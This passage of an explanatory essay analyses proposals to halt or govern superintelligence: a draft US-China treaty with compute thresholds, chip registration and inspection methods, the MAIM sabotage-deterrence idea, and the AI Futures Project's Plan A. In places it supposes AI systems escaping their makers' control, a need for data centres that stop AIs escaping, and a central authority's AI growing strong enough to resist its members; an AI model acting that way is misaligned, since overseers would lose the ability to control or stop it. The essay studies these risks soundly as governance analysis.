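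An Executive Council would govern the coalition. At first its only members would be the United States and China, and both would have to approve every decision. A Coalition Technical Body would work under the Council, keeping registers, proposing rules and coordinating inspections. Its director could change the limits at once in an emergency, but the change would lapse after 30 days unless both countries approved it. Other states could suggest amendments to the treaty, but the Council could amend it without their votes.

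Each of the two leading countries would therefore have a veto. This is safe for training runs, because a run would not go ahead if either country's inspectors objected. It is much less safe for inspections, because a "challenge inspection" of a suspected secret site would also need both votes. As the treaty is drafted, China could block an inspection in China, and the United States could block one at home. Baruch had insisted that no veto should protect a violator. If either country blocked an inspection, the other would have to rely on its own intelligence services, which the treaty would give access to all the Technical Body's information.

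### Limits on training, chips and research

The limits depend on how many arithmetic operations a developer uses to train a model. Scher and colleagues would rather limit what a model can do, but nobody can reliably predict a model's abilities before training it.

| Operations used | First training of a new model | Further training of an existing model |
|---|---|---|
| Up to $10^{22}$ | Free | Free |
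| $10^{22}$ to $10^{23}$ | Needs approval | Needs approval |
| $10^{23}$ to $10^{24}$ | Needs approval | Forbidden |
| Above $10^{24}$ | Forbidden | Forbidden |

For a run that needs approval, the developer would show inspectors its code and data and use only methods on an approved list. An American and a Chinese inspector on the site would both have to agree in writing before the run started.

The highest limit is the same as MAGIC's, and the best models had already exceeded it. By the middle of 2025, developers had trained between 50 and 100 models with more than $10^{24}$ operations. People could keep using these models, so the treaty would freeze AI at roughly its existing level. Any unauthorized run above the limits would count as an attempt to build superintelligence, whatever the developer's intentions. The Acheson-Lilienthal plan dealt with intent in much the same way.

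The treaty would exempt some specialized systems, such as self-driving cars and medical tools, and encourage research on specific applications. Like MAGIC's ban, it would therefore do little to restrict narrow AI that helps find submarines.

To enforce the limits on training, members would have to know where the chips are. The treaty measures computing power in equivalents of the H100, a widely used Nvidia AI chip. Anyone with a group of chips more powerful than 16 H100s, which cost about $500,000 in 2025, would have to keep them in a declared and monitored building. The chips could remain privately owned. Large data centres could stay where they were, while owners of small groups might have to move their chips into a bigger centre and use them over the internet.

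Governments would have 120 days to register all these chips. This looks optimistic, because Scher and colleagues' own timetable allows two years to find groups of 16 to 100 chips. They expect to find groups of more than 10,000 on the first day and groups of more than 1,000 by the tenth day. Inspectors would also track new chips from the factory to the data centre, and the Council could cap annual global production.

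Limits on chips would become less effective over time if researchers kept finding ways to do more with fewer chips. Scher and colleagues cite an estimate that the computation needed to reach a given level of ability falls by a factor of three every year. A single advance can have a much larger effect, as when the transformer, the design behind today's language models, cut the requirement by a factor of about seven. The treaty would therefore restrict research on better training methods for general-purpose AI, on training spread across many small sites, and on faster or more efficient AI chips. The Technical Body would decide which projects could continue under supervision and which had to stop, and each country would punish its own offenders. Scher and colleagues say that restricting research is normally a bad idea, but they see no other way to sustain a long halt.

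### How it would begin and end

Scher and colleagues sketch a path in which governments reach the treaty in stages. The United States and China would first make a joint declaration, including a promise not to be the first to use AI-driven cyberattacks on things like power grids and hospitals. Next they would set up secure lines between officials, tell each other every year about their most important AI systems, and give notice of large training runs. They would then negotiate the limits and test ways of checking them before the treaty took effect.

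The United States and China are far from an agreement. According to the Carnegie Endowment (2026), their first official talks on AI, in Geneva in 2024, made no meaningful progress. The Americans brought technical experts to discuss extreme risks, while the Chinese brought diplomats who wanted the United States to relax its controls on chip exports. National laws could come before a treaty. In the US Congress, *The Ban Artificial Superintelligence Act*, proposed by Sanders and Casar, would outlaw superintelligence and pause advanced AI until a new federal regulator is running.

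The treaty has no end date. Scher and colleagues suggest that members might lift the restrictions once researchers had spent years solving problems of AI control, experts agreed that the methods would work on a superintelligence, and governments could prevent serious misuse. Another possible condition is a globally monitored project to develop AI cautiously. In that case the coalition would eventually face the questions about votes, keys and ownership that it had postponed, but it would have had more time to answer them.

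### Who would own, license, inspect and punish?

OpenAI's *Governance of superintelligence* (2023) had already proposed a weaker authority. In it, three of the company's leaders, Sam Altman, Greg Brockman and Ilya Sutskever, wrote that the world would probably need something like the International Atomic Energy Agency (IAEA) for superintelligence. This authority would inspect and audit any project above a certain level of ability or computing power, test whether it met safety standards, and restrict how developers used and secured their models. They also suggested that the leading developers might agree to limit how fast AI improved each year. But they wanted superintelligence to be built safely. They thought stopping it would take something like a global surveillance regime, and that even this might fail.

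The Coalition for a Baruch Plan for AI, an alliance of ten non-governmental organizations, wants a much larger institution. Its founder, Rufo Guerreschi, describes three agencies in *Coalition for a Baruch Plan for AI*. One would set and enforce safety standards, another would provide secure computer systems for governing AI, and the third would be a public laboratory with several hundred billion dollars to develop safe AI. The plan is partly a multinational project like those of Hausenloy and Forethought, but it also includes a regulator.

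| | Draft treaty (2025) | OpenAI's proposed agency (2023) | Coalition for a Baruch Plan for AI |
|---|---|---|---|
| Owns AI systems | Companies and states, as now | Companies, or a joint project | A shared public laboratory, alongside others |
| Licenses | American and Chinese inspectors approve medium-sized training runs | The agency restricts the use of powerful models | The safety agency sets standards |
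| Inspects | The Technical Body, the United States and China | The agency | The safety agency |
| Punishes | States punish their own citizens; the Council can call for sanctions; members can use force | No penalties beyond restrictions on use | The safety agency enforces its standards |

The Coalition for a Baruch Plan for AI has thought as much about how to write a treaty as about what it should contain. In *Introducing the Coalition for a Baruch Plan for AI*, Guerreschi (2025) argued that ordinary negotiations would certainly fail and that Washington and Beijing should not draft the terms by themselves. He wanted an assembly of states modelled on the convention that wrote the US Constitution in 1787, with extra weight for the most powerful countries. By late 2026 the campaign was spending about $7,500 a month and had narrowed its efforts to reaching a dozen people who might persuade President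 Trump to lead a treaty together with China.

A laboratory owned by the authority would give members something in return for their restraint, but it would also bring back the danger that somebody might seize it. The draft treaty avoids this danger by giving the authority only information and the power to refuse permission. The treaty therefore depends almost entirely on whether inspectors can tell who is cheating.

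### What could inspectors find out?

Scher and Thiergart (2024), in *Mechanisms to Verify International Agreements About AI Development*, survey ways one country could check another's compliance. They assume a rich and capable government is trying to deceive the inspectors. Each method has gaps, so inspectors would need to combine several.

An authority would naturally start with sales records, which could show where most AI chips went. Nvidia designs most of these chips, the Taiwanese company TSMC makes about 90 per cent of the most advanced ones, and the Dutch company ASML is the only maker of a machine that TSMC needs. Even secret government projects have probably bought their chips through ordinary suppliers at some stage. But records are of little use once chips reach the black market. Scher and colleagues think smugglers have probably brought between 100,000 and a million H100s into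 China, and even the lower figure would be enough for more than 6,000 groups of 16. China also has a growing chip industry, which foreign inspectors would find harder to follow.

Inspectors who visit a site can count the chips, check their serial numbers and install cameras to make sure nobody removes any. Governments could start immediately with existing technology. But inspections work only at sites that inspectors know about and may enter, and inspectors can't tell what a chip is calculating by looking at it.

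Electricity use can help reveal an unknown site. One H100 draws 700 watts, so 10,000 of them need 7 megawatts before cooling. Satellites can detect the substations that supply this much power and the heat the chips give off. A government might hide a data centre inside an aluminium smelter, which also uses a lot of electricity, so inspectors would have to visit smelters too. Sixteen H100s draw only about 11 kilowatts, too little to stand out. Inside a known data centre, changes in power use may help show whether chips are training a model or only running one, but Scher and Thiergart doubt that this would work against a government trying to disguise the difference.

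Inspectors could learn more from monitoring built into the chips. Several servers could send signals to a chip and estimate roughly where it is from how long its replies take. The chip would sign each reply with a secret key, but anyone who extracted the key could use another device to impersonate the chip. A tamper-resistant processor attached to each chip could also check whether the contents of the chip's memory match what the owner says the chip is doing. Scher and Thiergart think engineers could design and test one version of this processor in under two years and then fit it to existing chips. Scher and colleagues expect it to take two to five years to develop methods that can withstand a government's attempts to defeat them. Until then, inspectors would have to be present in person.

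A simpler method is to slow the connections between chips. Chips that train a model together must constantly exchange corrections to it, while chips running a finished model mostly send out text. Inspectors could let groups of 128 chips communicate quickly among themselves but only slowly with the outside. The chips could still answer users' questions but would be very inefficient in a large training run. Training methods that need less communication would weaken this safeguard, which is one reason the treaty would restrict research on them.

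None of this would do much to enforce the ban on research. *Verifying Restrictions on Frontier AI Research* (Scher, 2026) cites a study of the innovations behind two leading models, Llama 3 and DeepSeek-V3. Researchers had developed about half of these innovations with the equivalent of fewer than eight H100s, and eight is half the number anyone could own without declaring them. Scher knows of no method that could reliably find every group of chips that small. He lists 28 ways of checking compliance with a research ban, and several of the best depend on people.

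Inspectors could interview researchers about their recent work and ask why someone had left a job or stopped publishing. Scher thinks there are probably tens of thousands of researchers worth watching, so this is feasible. But a well-prepared researcher could lie, and scientists have not shown that lie detectors can reliably screen people. The treaty would also allow an official from the researcher's own country to supervise the interview. The official's presence is meant to protect the researcher from foreign inspectors, but it could frighten a researcher who wanted to talk.

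A whistleblower can expose a project that nobody suspected. The treaty would promise informants protection from retaliation and offer them and their families asylum. Scher also suggests rewards, and notes that an American financial regulator has paid informants more than $2 billion since 2010. But if nobody comes forward, that is only weak evidence that nobody is cheating, because a secret project may be small, and its staff may be loyal or unable to leave the country.

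The National Institute for Public Policy (2026), an American defence think tank, argues that China would sign a treaty and cheat, while courts and regulators would make American companies obey it. Under the draft treaty, however, American inspectors and spies would also check whether China was complying. The objection is stronger against checks that rely on people, because secrets probably leak more easily from an American company than from a Chinese military laboratory.

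Automation could make witnesses much less useful. AI systems already do some of the research at leading companies, and Scher expects them to do a large share of it, perhaps all, by the time any treaty takes effect. A secret project would then need chips and a capable model but hardly any people who might talk. Scher considers hidden data centres the hardest problem. Scher and colleagues assumed in their draft that people could not greatly speed up AI research just by using the models of August 2025. With better models, inspectors would also have to check what people were asking AI to do. That would be far more intrusive than counting chips, and Scher and colleagues think it might become impossible.

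Cheats would still have trouble using what they discovered. Small experiments often mislead, so researchers normally test an idea at a larger scale before they rely on it, and inspectors would be supervising most of the large data centres. They, or their software, could search the training code there for undeclared methods. A secret team might therefore make a breakthrough but be unable to exploit it without a large hidden data centre. Inspectors would have a good chance of finding a data centre that size, though probably not every group of a few dozen chips.

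### How long would a breakout take?

The limit of 16 chips is meant to make secret training too slow to be worthwhile. At 8-bit precision, a rough form of arithmetic that is good enough for training, one H100 can do about $1.98\times10^{15}$ operations a second. In practice chips spend much of their time waiting for data. Scher and colleagues assume that a skilled team could get half the theoretical speed, which they call realistic but optimistic. Sixteen chips would then manage

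$$16 \times 1.98\times10^{15} \times 0.5 \approx 1.58\times10^{16}$$

operations a second. To reach the prohibited size they would need

$$\frac{10^{24}}{1.58\times10^{16}} \approx 6.3\times10^{7}\ \text{seconds},$$

which is 731 days, or two years. They would reach $10^{22}$ operations, where a run begins to need approval, in just over a week.

If better algorithms keep cutting the computation needed to reach a given ability by a factor of three each year, the same 16 chips could produce an equally capable model in a third of the time after one year.

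| Years of progress in algorithms | Operations needed for the same ability | Time on 16 H100s |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | $1.0\times10^{24}$ | 731 days |
| 1 | $3.3\times10^{23}$ | 244 days |
| 2 | $1.1\times10^{23}$ | 81 days |
| 3 | $3.7\times10^{22}$ | 27 days |
| 5 | $4.1\times10^{21}$ | 3 days |

After a little over four years, a developer could train such a model with fewer than $10^{22}$ operations and would not need permission. To keep the time at two years, the authority would have to lower the limit on undeclared chips from 16 to about five after one year and to less than one after three. It would soon be inspecting home computers, which Scher and colleagues call morally undesirable and possibly unworkable. A single advance as large as the transformer would cut the two years to about 100 days without warning.

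The table assumes that research continues at its old pace. Scher guesses that a ban would reduce frontier research effort to between 1 and 10 per cent of its former level, though he calls the figure speculative. Progress would probably slow a great deal, but nobody knows by how much, especially if a few people can direct thousands of AI researchers.

A model trained with $10^{24}$ operations would also fall far short of superintelligence, since many existing models used more. Forethought proposes a limit of $10^{27}$ operations for its project, which 16 chips would need 2,000 years to reach with today's algorithms. Someone with 16 chips is therefore less of a danger than a government, which could secretly link hundreds of 16-chip groups or expel the inspectors from a data centre it had already declared.

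A data centre with 100,000 H100s could do $10^{24}$ operations in less than three hours, and a thousand times as many in about four months. Inspectors would need extremely good records of how the chips were used, because a forbidden run could fit into a gap of three hours, about 0.4 per cent of a month. Scher and colleagues acknowledge that keeping the chips makes a quick breakout easier. If the world dismantled its AI chips and the factories that make them, a cheat might need a decade or more to rebuild. Scher and colleagues still prefer to keep the chips because existing AI is so useful, and they trust inspection and the threat of force to compensate for the quicker breakout.

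### Would enforcement bring back the first strike?

The treaty's first responses to suspected cheating are mild. A member could demand that another explain itself within five days. The Council could order closer monitoring, make a violator give up hardware or call for sanctions. If these failed, or if there were no time for them, Article XII would allow "Protective Actions". A member with credible evidence that someone was trying to build superintelligence could sabotage the project with a cyberattack, seize its chips or bomb its data centres.

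The member would not need the Council's permission, and the target would not have to belong to the coalition. A country that wanted to leave the coalition would have to give a year's notice and surrender or disable its large groups of chips and its chipmaking machines. Even after it left, other states could attack it if it tried to build superintelligence.

This is the attack on a rival's AI project that many strategists already fear, but with legal permission. The attacker would also judge the evidence for itself, at least at first, and evidence of secret computing could easily mislead. As a hypothetical example, if one country in a hundred had a secret project, and intelligence agencies correctly flagged 90 per cent of the guilty countries but also 5 per cent of the innocent ones, only about 15 per cent of the flagged countries would be guilty. If a second, independent and equally reliable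 source also flagged a country, the probability of guilt would rise to about 77 per cent. A challenge inspection could be that second source, but the United States or China could veto one on its own territory.

Scher and colleagues have three answers to the objection that the treaty invites war. First, states already claim a right to defend themselves and would use force against a project they believed might kill everyone, whether or not a treaty mentioned it. Second, a clear threat should deter cheating better than a vague one, so that nobody has to carry it out. Third, a written rule can limit the violence. Attackers would have to try other methods first except in an emergency, use no more force than necessary, publish their reasons and stop once the danger was over. They could not annex territory or overthrow a government. Other members would promise not to retaliate, and the Council would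 review each attack afterwards.

These rules could well make a strike on a weak country smaller and less likely to spread. Disabling a data centre is easier than conquering a city, and an attacker could often do it with few deaths. Scher and colleagues cite as precedents the computer virus Stuxnet, which destroyed Iranian centrifuges in 2010, and the Israeli and American air strikes on Iran's nuclear sites in June 2025. But Iran, unlike China, had no nuclear weapons to retaliate with. If the United States bombed a data centre in China, China's promise not to retaliate would probably do little to restrain it, particularly if China denied the accusation. The Council's review would not help either, because the United States could veto any finding against itself.

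If a rival attempted a breakout, a government could stop its training run without firing a missile. Scher and colleagues mention switches that would let the United States and China permanently disable each other's data centres, chips that stop working unless several countries keep renewing their licences, and moving important data centres to third countries. But a government could also use such controls to shut down much of a rival's economy in a quarrel over trade or Taiwan, and both sides might fear losing their chips at the start of a crisis. The draft leaves these measures as options.

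Force could therefore plausibly hold small countries to the treaty, but not the two that would run it. For those two, the treaty would have to rely mainly on their own fear of superintelligence. If both governments believed that a secret project would probably kill their own people too, neither would have much reason to start one, and fairly good inspections might be enough to reassure them. If either came to think it could control a superintelligence, the other would have to choose between attacking a nuclear power and letting it win.

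## Could rival states keep the peace without a central authority?

Under the draft treaty by Scher and colleagues, the United States and China would mostly police each other, with help from a small international body. Other strategists think states could manage with even less central authority. Some want every state to threaten to disable any AI project that might let a rival dominate the world. Others want the United States and China to strike a detailed bargain, open their data centres to each other's inspectors, and keep the means to destroy each other's computers.

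If either idea worked, Bostrom would be wrong to think that only effective global governance can reliably stop a first strike. He would be less wrong than he might appear, though, because a bargain between two governments would count as such governance if it held reliably. It remains unclear whether states also need a central body with its own powers.

### Mutual Assured AI Malfunction

In *Superintelligence Strategy*, Hendrycks and colleagues coined the name Mutual Assured AI Malfunction (MAIM) for a form of deterrence loosely modelled on nuclear deterrence. A state considering an aggressive bid for dominance through AI should expect its rivals to sabotage the project before it succeeds, which should deter it from trying.

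Hendrycks and Khoja (2025) argue in *AI Deterrence Is Our Best Option* that states would try to deter each other from building superintelligence even if nobody recommended it. An American promise to use superintelligence peacefully would not reassure Russia, for example, and even allies would worry that the system might escape its makers' control. Rivals also have the means to interfere. The most advanced AI needs billions of dollars' worth of hardware, in buildings too large and hot to put underground easily. Most AI companies guard their secrets poorly, and the supply of the best chips is fragile. Fixing these weaknesses would take time and money that a country wanted to spend on getting ahead.

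A nuclear power threatens to retaliate after an attack, whereas a state practising MAIM acts before its rival has finished building advanced AI. MAIM therefore works even if the victim never learns who was responsible. Hendrycks and Khoja compare it to the American effort to stop Iran's nuclear programme. MAIM is a standing threat to strike first, though at machines rather than cities. It is meant to hold off the most dangerous development for some years, until states can set up a more stable arrangement.

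Critics doubt that the threat would stop a determined rival. Hendrycks and Khoja quote an objection from Iskander Rehman and colleagues at RAND, a research institute that works on defence. A state that gives up its AI programme loses the programme, and a state that carries on until somebody sabotages it loses much the same thing, so it might as well try. Some invented numbers show how demanding this makes deterrence. Let $W$ be the value of winning the race, $C$ the extra loss from being sabotaged instead of stopping voluntarily, and $q$ the chance that sabotage succeeds. Racing is worse than stopping only if

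$$(1-q)W - qC < 0, \quad\text{so}\quad q > \frac{W}{W+C}.$$

If winning is worth 1,000 to a state and it loses an extra 50 if it is sabotaged, sabotage has to succeed more than 95 per cent of the time to deter it. If rivals could raise that loss by 200 through further punishment, 80 per cent would be enough. The state can also rebuild and try again, and sabotage that works 95 per cent of the time has a 23 per cent chance of failing at least once in five attempts.

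Hendrycks and Khoja reply that MAIM can help even if it doesn't stop the race. A state that expects interference has to spend money on protection, and if the threats focus on the riskiest methods, it has a reason to choose safer ones. If it refuses all talks and fortifies its data centres, it reveals its intentions to other states. *Against racing to AGI* (2025) similarly argues that although a permanent halt to AI through deterrence is implausible, mutual deterrence slows both sides down, whereas a race speeds them up.

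### Seeing, judging and responding in time

Jason Ross Arnold argues in AI Frontiers' *Superintelligence Deterrence Has an Observability Problem* (2025) that governments would find it harder to observe each other's AI progress than Mutual Assured AI Malfunction (MAIM) assumes. Hendrycks and Khoja agree that poor visibility and sudden breakthroughs make conflict more likely, but say that any race to superintelligence has this problem, with or without MAIM. That answers the charge that MAIM creates the problem, but does not show that MAIM can work despite it. A government cannot deter a project it does not know about, and it may attack a rival over a project that does not exist.

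Their remedy is more transparency, such as checks on chip locations and AI-assisted inspections of data centres. *Verification for International AI Governance* (2025) finds that, within a few years, governments could probably check how data centres develop and run AI if they made a serious effort. One scheme would combine purpose-built monitoring hardware with a data centre that both sides had verified, where they could analyse sensitive information without revealing it.

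States also need some idea of what would provoke an attack. The main red line in MAIM is an "intelligence recursion", in which AI systems do AI research without human help. MIRI's *Refining MAIM* points out that such plans assume there is a level of progress that outsiders can detect and interrupt in time to prevent smarter-than-human AI. Companies may cross that level gradually. Daniel Kokotajlo, a former OpenAI researcher, said on Lawfare's *Scaling Laws* podcast that by August 2026 AI was already writing huge amounts of the code at Anthropic and OpenAI, although neither company had fully automated its research. A foreign intelligence service could easily miss the point at which the remaining humans stopped making a difference.

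Hendrycks and Khoja think deterrence can work without exact lines. American generals have indicated that they might answer a sufficiently destructive cyberattack with nuclear weapons, and no rival has taken down the American power grid, even though the threshold is not precisely defined. But a government knows when it is attacking a power grid, while a company that gradually automates its research could cross the line without intending to, or persuade itself that it had not. Hendrycks and Khoja want governments to keep discussing specific cases, and see mild interference as a last way to signal that someone has gone too far.

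Even a clear line is useless if there is no time to respond. David Abecassis, one of the researchers behind the draft treaty, has argued that a recursion might produce superintelligence in only days or weeks. Hendrycks and Khoja answer that it would take months to years by most projections. In *Mutual sabotage of AI probably won't work*, Peter Wildeford and Oscar Delaney doubt that either superpower could pull decisively ahead when the two are only months apart. Hendrycks and Khoja reply that a recursion could turn a small lead into a huge one. Both replies can be true, but only if the intelligence explosion is fast enough to make a lead of a few months decisive and slow enough for a government to notice it, argue about it and act.

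The response also has to stay limited. Under MAIM, states would follow an escalation ladder, starting with minor disruption and threatening worse. Rehman and colleagues fear that poor intelligence would lead to premature attacks, and call the threat "unilateral and coercive". Hendrycks and Khoja say the bid for total power is the coercive act and sabotaging it is self-defence. They expect other governments to accept this view as the stakes become obvious. But to prevent a war, the government whose project was sabotaged would have to accept it too.

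Better security could make escalation more likely. *Against racing to AGI* warns that if AI projects became very resistant to cyberattack and other covert sabotage, the threat would depend entirely on missiles, which would be dangerously unstable. Hendrycks and Khoja advise states not to fortify their projects in ways that rivals could see as a drastic escalation, but the weaknesses that allow sabotage also allow theft. Hendrycks and Khoja also accept that a country with a weak AI programme, such as Russia, might prefer outright war if it lost hope of disrupting its rivals or stealing their best models.

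Mutual Assured AI Malfunction (MAIM) does not guarantee that both sides would lose their AI projects. If states came to rely on AI for their cyber defences, the first to attack might disable its rival's AI, keep its own and face only a weak response. Sabotage could then help one state dominate the other, the outcome it was meant to prevent.

The more stable versions of MAIM begin to resemble the draft treaty. Hendrycks and Khoja say that a minimal version needs no new agreement, but that a better one includes verification and enforcement. They expect states to accept inspectors only after they have learned to fear sabotage. The draft treaty by Scher and colleagues would set up inspections first and keep the threat of force in reserve. Under both the treaty and MAIM, a nuclear power could ultimately decide for itself whether to attack another's data centres.

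### A bargain between the United States and China

The AI Futures Project's *AI 2040: Plan A*, published in July 2026, is a much more detailed alternative. Kokotajlo runs the project, a small forecasting group known for *AI 2027*, a scenario that ended in human extinction or an irreversible concentration of power. *Plan A* is also a year-by-year story, but it is a recommendation rather than a prediction. In it, the American government makes wise choices throughout, while other countries follow their own interests and cheat when it benefits them. Superintelligence arrives in 2040, ten years later than it would have without a deal. According to *AI 2027's author returns with a plan to change the ending*, 80,000 Hours' summary of an interview with Kokotajlo, the team puts the chance of something like this happening at 5 to 20 per cent.

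The writer Scott Alexander, who contributed to the scenario, explains the deal in Astral Codex Ten's *Introducing Plan A* (2026). The two governments would first take joint control of the supply of new chips. The few factories that make AI chips are all in the United States, China or countries that depend on one of them. These factories would sell only to licensed customers, and both governments would send auditors to check that they did.

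Finding the existing chips would take more work, but the AI Futures Project estimates that the United States and China could locate 98.5 per cent of them using electricity use and sales records. The chips' owners would then have to move them into licensed data centres, where each country's inspectors could check what the other country was doing. Alexander says engineers would need one or two years to get the monitoring technology ready. The first equipment would cost less than $10 billion, and monitoring would add perhaps 0.1 to 1 per cent to the price of each new data centre.

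Companies such as Anthropic and Alibaba would keep training and selling AI, but both countries would limit its abilities, raising the limit at the same time and by the same amount. The countries would raise it quickly in the early 2030s, then pause around the mid-2030s, when AI reached the level of the most gifted humans. Vast numbers of these AIs would work on making a superintelligence safe, inside data centres designed to stop them from escaping.

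*A short summary of AI 2040* quotes the scenario's account of the last part of the deal, "mutually assured compute destruction". China would put its new data centres in Canada and the United States would put its own in Mongolia, each within easy reach of the other side's army. If the deal collapsed, American and Canadian forces would move to seize the Chinese computers, and China would destroy the computers first. In Mongolia, the roles would be reversed. American chips would also stop working unless China kept sending them an encrypted signal, and Chinese chips would need one from the United States. These measures would return the world roughly to where it stood before the deal, so neither side could use the years of peace to prepare for a faster race.

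Each country would regulate its own companies and let the others see the results, with no global regulator in charge. Most other countries would eventually join a consortium that gave them some influence and a share of the benefits.

### Many developers, for a decade or two

MAGIC and Intelsat for AGI would concentrate the most advanced work in one project, but the AI Futures Project wants many companies in many countries to reach about the same level of AI capability. Kokotajlo thinks a monopoly would be terrible, because a few chief executives, or perhaps one president, would command an army of AI geniuses whose values nobody else could examine. His four principles for the deal include publishing how developers train their models. If everyone can read the research and no one is allowed to rush ahead, slower companies and countries will tend to catch up. The models themselves would stay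 closely guarded, because a secret project could use a stolen one to start an intelligence explosion.

This should also make a first strike less tempting, because no state would expect a rival to gain a decisive lead. But equal AI would not guarantee equal power. Alexander points out that if the American economy grew by 150 per cent a year and the Chinese economy by 100 per cent, the United States would be about nine times larger relative to China after ten years. In the scenario, governments therefore keep the fastest growth inside monitored zones and cap it at one doubling a year. An agreement that began with chips would by then cover algorithms, robots and factories. Two states can apparently do without a central authority only if each gives the other extensive access to its economy.

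The AI Futures Project does not expect such a deal to last. START and New START, the treaties that limited American and Russian nuclear weapons, survived for about three decades before the last of them expired in 2026. The nuclear agreement with Iran lasted barely two years. If China concealed the missing 1.5 per cent of chips and used them for a secret military project, it could eventually gain a decisive advantage, though the Project calculates that this would take more than a decade. Chips and algorithms also keep improving, so a university laboratory might one day be able to train a dangerous system. Alexander adds that a long delay would leave people exposed to nuclear war and engineered diseases that good AI might help prevent.

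Plan A therefore uses the agreement to make progress while it holds. It expresses some sympathy for a complete shutdown, which it calls Plan S, and accepts that a shutdown would be better if the deal were stable and stronger AI did little to help with safety. But it warns that a shutdown could collapse after about ten years and the race would then resume in worse conditions.

### Would either government destroy the computers?

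Plan A restrains software but lets the amount of computing power keep growing. In *Plan A’s problem with dry tinder*, Tom Davidson of Forethought compares this to stopping a fire at the city gates and then filling the city with wooden buildings. If the deal broke down, the extra chips would make an intelligence explosion much faster. He uses the AI Futures Project's own estimate that ten times as much computing power makes the explosion about five times as fast. The last column below assumes that the explosion would have taken a year in 2030.

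| Start of year | Computing power | Speed of explosion | Length of explosion |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2030 | 1 | 1 | 1 year |
| 2033 | 100 | 25 | 15 days |
| 2040 | 10,000 | 625 | 14 hours |

A reader of the essay's LessWrong version doubted the last figures because some experiments take a fixed time however many chips are available. The figures are therefore better read as a warning about direction than as a forecast. But even an explosion lasting two weeks would leave little time for diplomacy.

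The threat to destroy the computers has to make up for this. The other side would need to detect a violation within days or hours, even if the violator had millions of expert AIs looking for weaknesses in the monitoring. It would then have to reach the data centres before troops arrived to defend them or the violator copied its best models elsewhere.

Davidson worries most that a government able to do all this would decide against it. In nuclear deterrence, the United States does not attack Russia because Russia would retaliate. But the same fear might lead China to leave a cheating American project alone, to avoid losing its own data centres. Destroying the American data centres would also not be enough, because robots could soon rebuild them. China would have to destroy American chip factories and much of the new automated industry too, and expect to lose its own. By then, these could make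 up most of both economies.

As a rough illustration, suppose that destroying the computers would do China 30 units of harm but spare it 100 if the Americans were cheating. China should then act only if it thinks cheating is more than 30 per cent likely. If the Americans had already copied their models to a safe place, acting might spare China only 40 units, and the threshold would rise to 75 per cent. Better evidence takes time to collect, and an intelligence explosion could be over before China has it.

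The destruction would also set China back more than the United States. Davidson notes that in the scenario the United States has 35 per cent of the world's computing power in 2040 and China has 20 per cent. Both also keep some older chips in storage, out of the other's reach, and the United States holds 80 per cent of these while China holds 8 per cent. China would therefore go from more than half as much computing power as the United States to a tenth as much. That gives China another reason to hesitate, and a ruthless American government might see an advantage in ending the deal.

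Davidson suggests letting highly reliable AI systems bomb the data centres automatically when they detect a violation. This would make the threat believable, but a false alarm could wreck two economies before anyone checked it. He also suggests stopping chip production and letting software improve slowly. There would be less to destroy and a collapse would be less sudden, although secret projects could steal software more easily than hardware. He is unsure which approach is safer but would start with software, since governments could add chips later much more easily than they could scrap them. He remains sympathetic to Plan A overall.

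One of its authors, Thomas Larsen, accepts most of the logic. *A short summary of AI 2040* reports his view that building more data centres makes sense only if secret projects are a serious danger, verification is reliable and rivals can reliably destroy each other's computers.

### Who would decide what is allowed?

Transparency can show that a company has tried something new, but governments must still decide whether to permit it. The essay *AI 2040: Is it Actually a Deal?* objects that Plan A is only half a deal, because it has elaborate rules for watching and destroying computers but almost none for settling disagreements. In one episode of the scenario, a Chinese company finds a way for AI to keep learning while it works. Chinese regulators think it is fine, but American regulators want to ban it. The two presidents bargain, threaten and shout at each other until China gives in. In general,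 the members ban whatever most nations consider unsafe, giving more weight to nations with more bargaining power.

The critic argues that serious agreements are supposed to replace this sort of contest with something more predictable, as the World Trade Organization's procedures do for trade disputes. Without such rules, a government would be giving its greatest rival the power to cripple its economy without knowing how the two would resolve their first dispute. A government might also use that power for reasons unrelated to AI safety. For example, if China came to depend less on AI chips than the United States did, it could gain by triggering the destruction of both countries' computers. Evidence of a dangerous AI project might also be less clear than a radar signal of an incoming missile, because it might consist of experts disagreeing.

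Kokotajlo replied that his team had debated how much structure to include and would welcome a better procedure. He thinks even a loose arrangement, in which countries can see each other's research and improvise case by case, would be significantly better than the present situation. The critic answered that the looseness might prevent anyone from signing, because leaders would be exchanging a vague risk from AI for a definite one from their main adversary.

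In his interview with 80,000 Hours, Kokotajlo compares the arrangement he has in mind to the wartime alliance between the United States and the Soviet Union. The two countries distrusted and spied on each other, but hundreds of officials coordinated constantly without a single grand treaty. The alliance shows that enemies can work together closely under pressure. It gives less reason to expect such cooperation to last, since the two governments had failed to agree on the atomic bomb within about a year of winning the war.

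Plan A could borrow a rule from the draft treaty under which a new method that needs both countries' approval stays forbidden until they agree. The presidents would then not have to argue over it. This rule treats the two countries equally and favours caution, but it would let either one block progress whenever the status quo suited it.

### A shared authority that its members can stop

Deterrence can also be combined with central control. *AGI governance through multi-sovereign deterrence* proposes a Multi-Sovereign AI Deterrence Strategy, which extends MAIM and builds on earlier plans for centralized international control. States would share an authority over advanced computing but keep independent means of stopping it, so a faction that took over the authority could not rely on its own officials to protect it.

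The safety of letting member states shut down a central authority depends on how many of them must act together. Suppose any one of five states could shut it down, and each had a 2 per cent chance a year of trying to do so by mistake or out of spite. The authority would then face a wrongful shutdown in about 10 per cent of years. If two states had to act together, the figure would fall to about 0.4 per cent. In a real emergency, if each state had an 80 per cent chance of acting, at least two would act more than 99 per cent of the time. These figures assume that the states decide independently, but false intelligence from a common source could mislead several at once, and a usurper might bribe or frighten several. The members would also have to act before the authority's AI became strong enough to resist them.

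### Where each remedy can work

Bostrom's case for a powerful institution is weakest if states fear each other but have nothing to gain by attacking, and if each can see the other's important projects. They then need only enough evidence to keep their fear from making a first strike look safer than waiting. Mutual inspections like Plan A's could provide it. A neutral inspectorate might be more convincing than a rival's officials, but peace would not depend on giving it an army or a monopoly on AI. MAIM could also restrain states in this situation without a signed agreement, but it is more likely than inspections to cause an accident because each government has to guess what the other will tolerate.

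Threats of sabotage cannot deter a project that nobody has found, and suspicion can direct them at innocent ones. Governments would need a right to enter suspicious sites, which they can get only by agreement. An inspectorate that no member could keep out would be better than two rivals who can each refuse entry. This is the best argument for some central authority even where nobody wants a war. But in the debate that followed the AI Futures Project's announcement, one participant considered the case where the American and Chinese governments both learned of an extremely efficient way to build superintelligence. Each could run one secretly, and the deal would survive only if both were frightened enough of the technology to leave it alone. Neither a bargain nor an inspectorate could offer much reassurance in that case.

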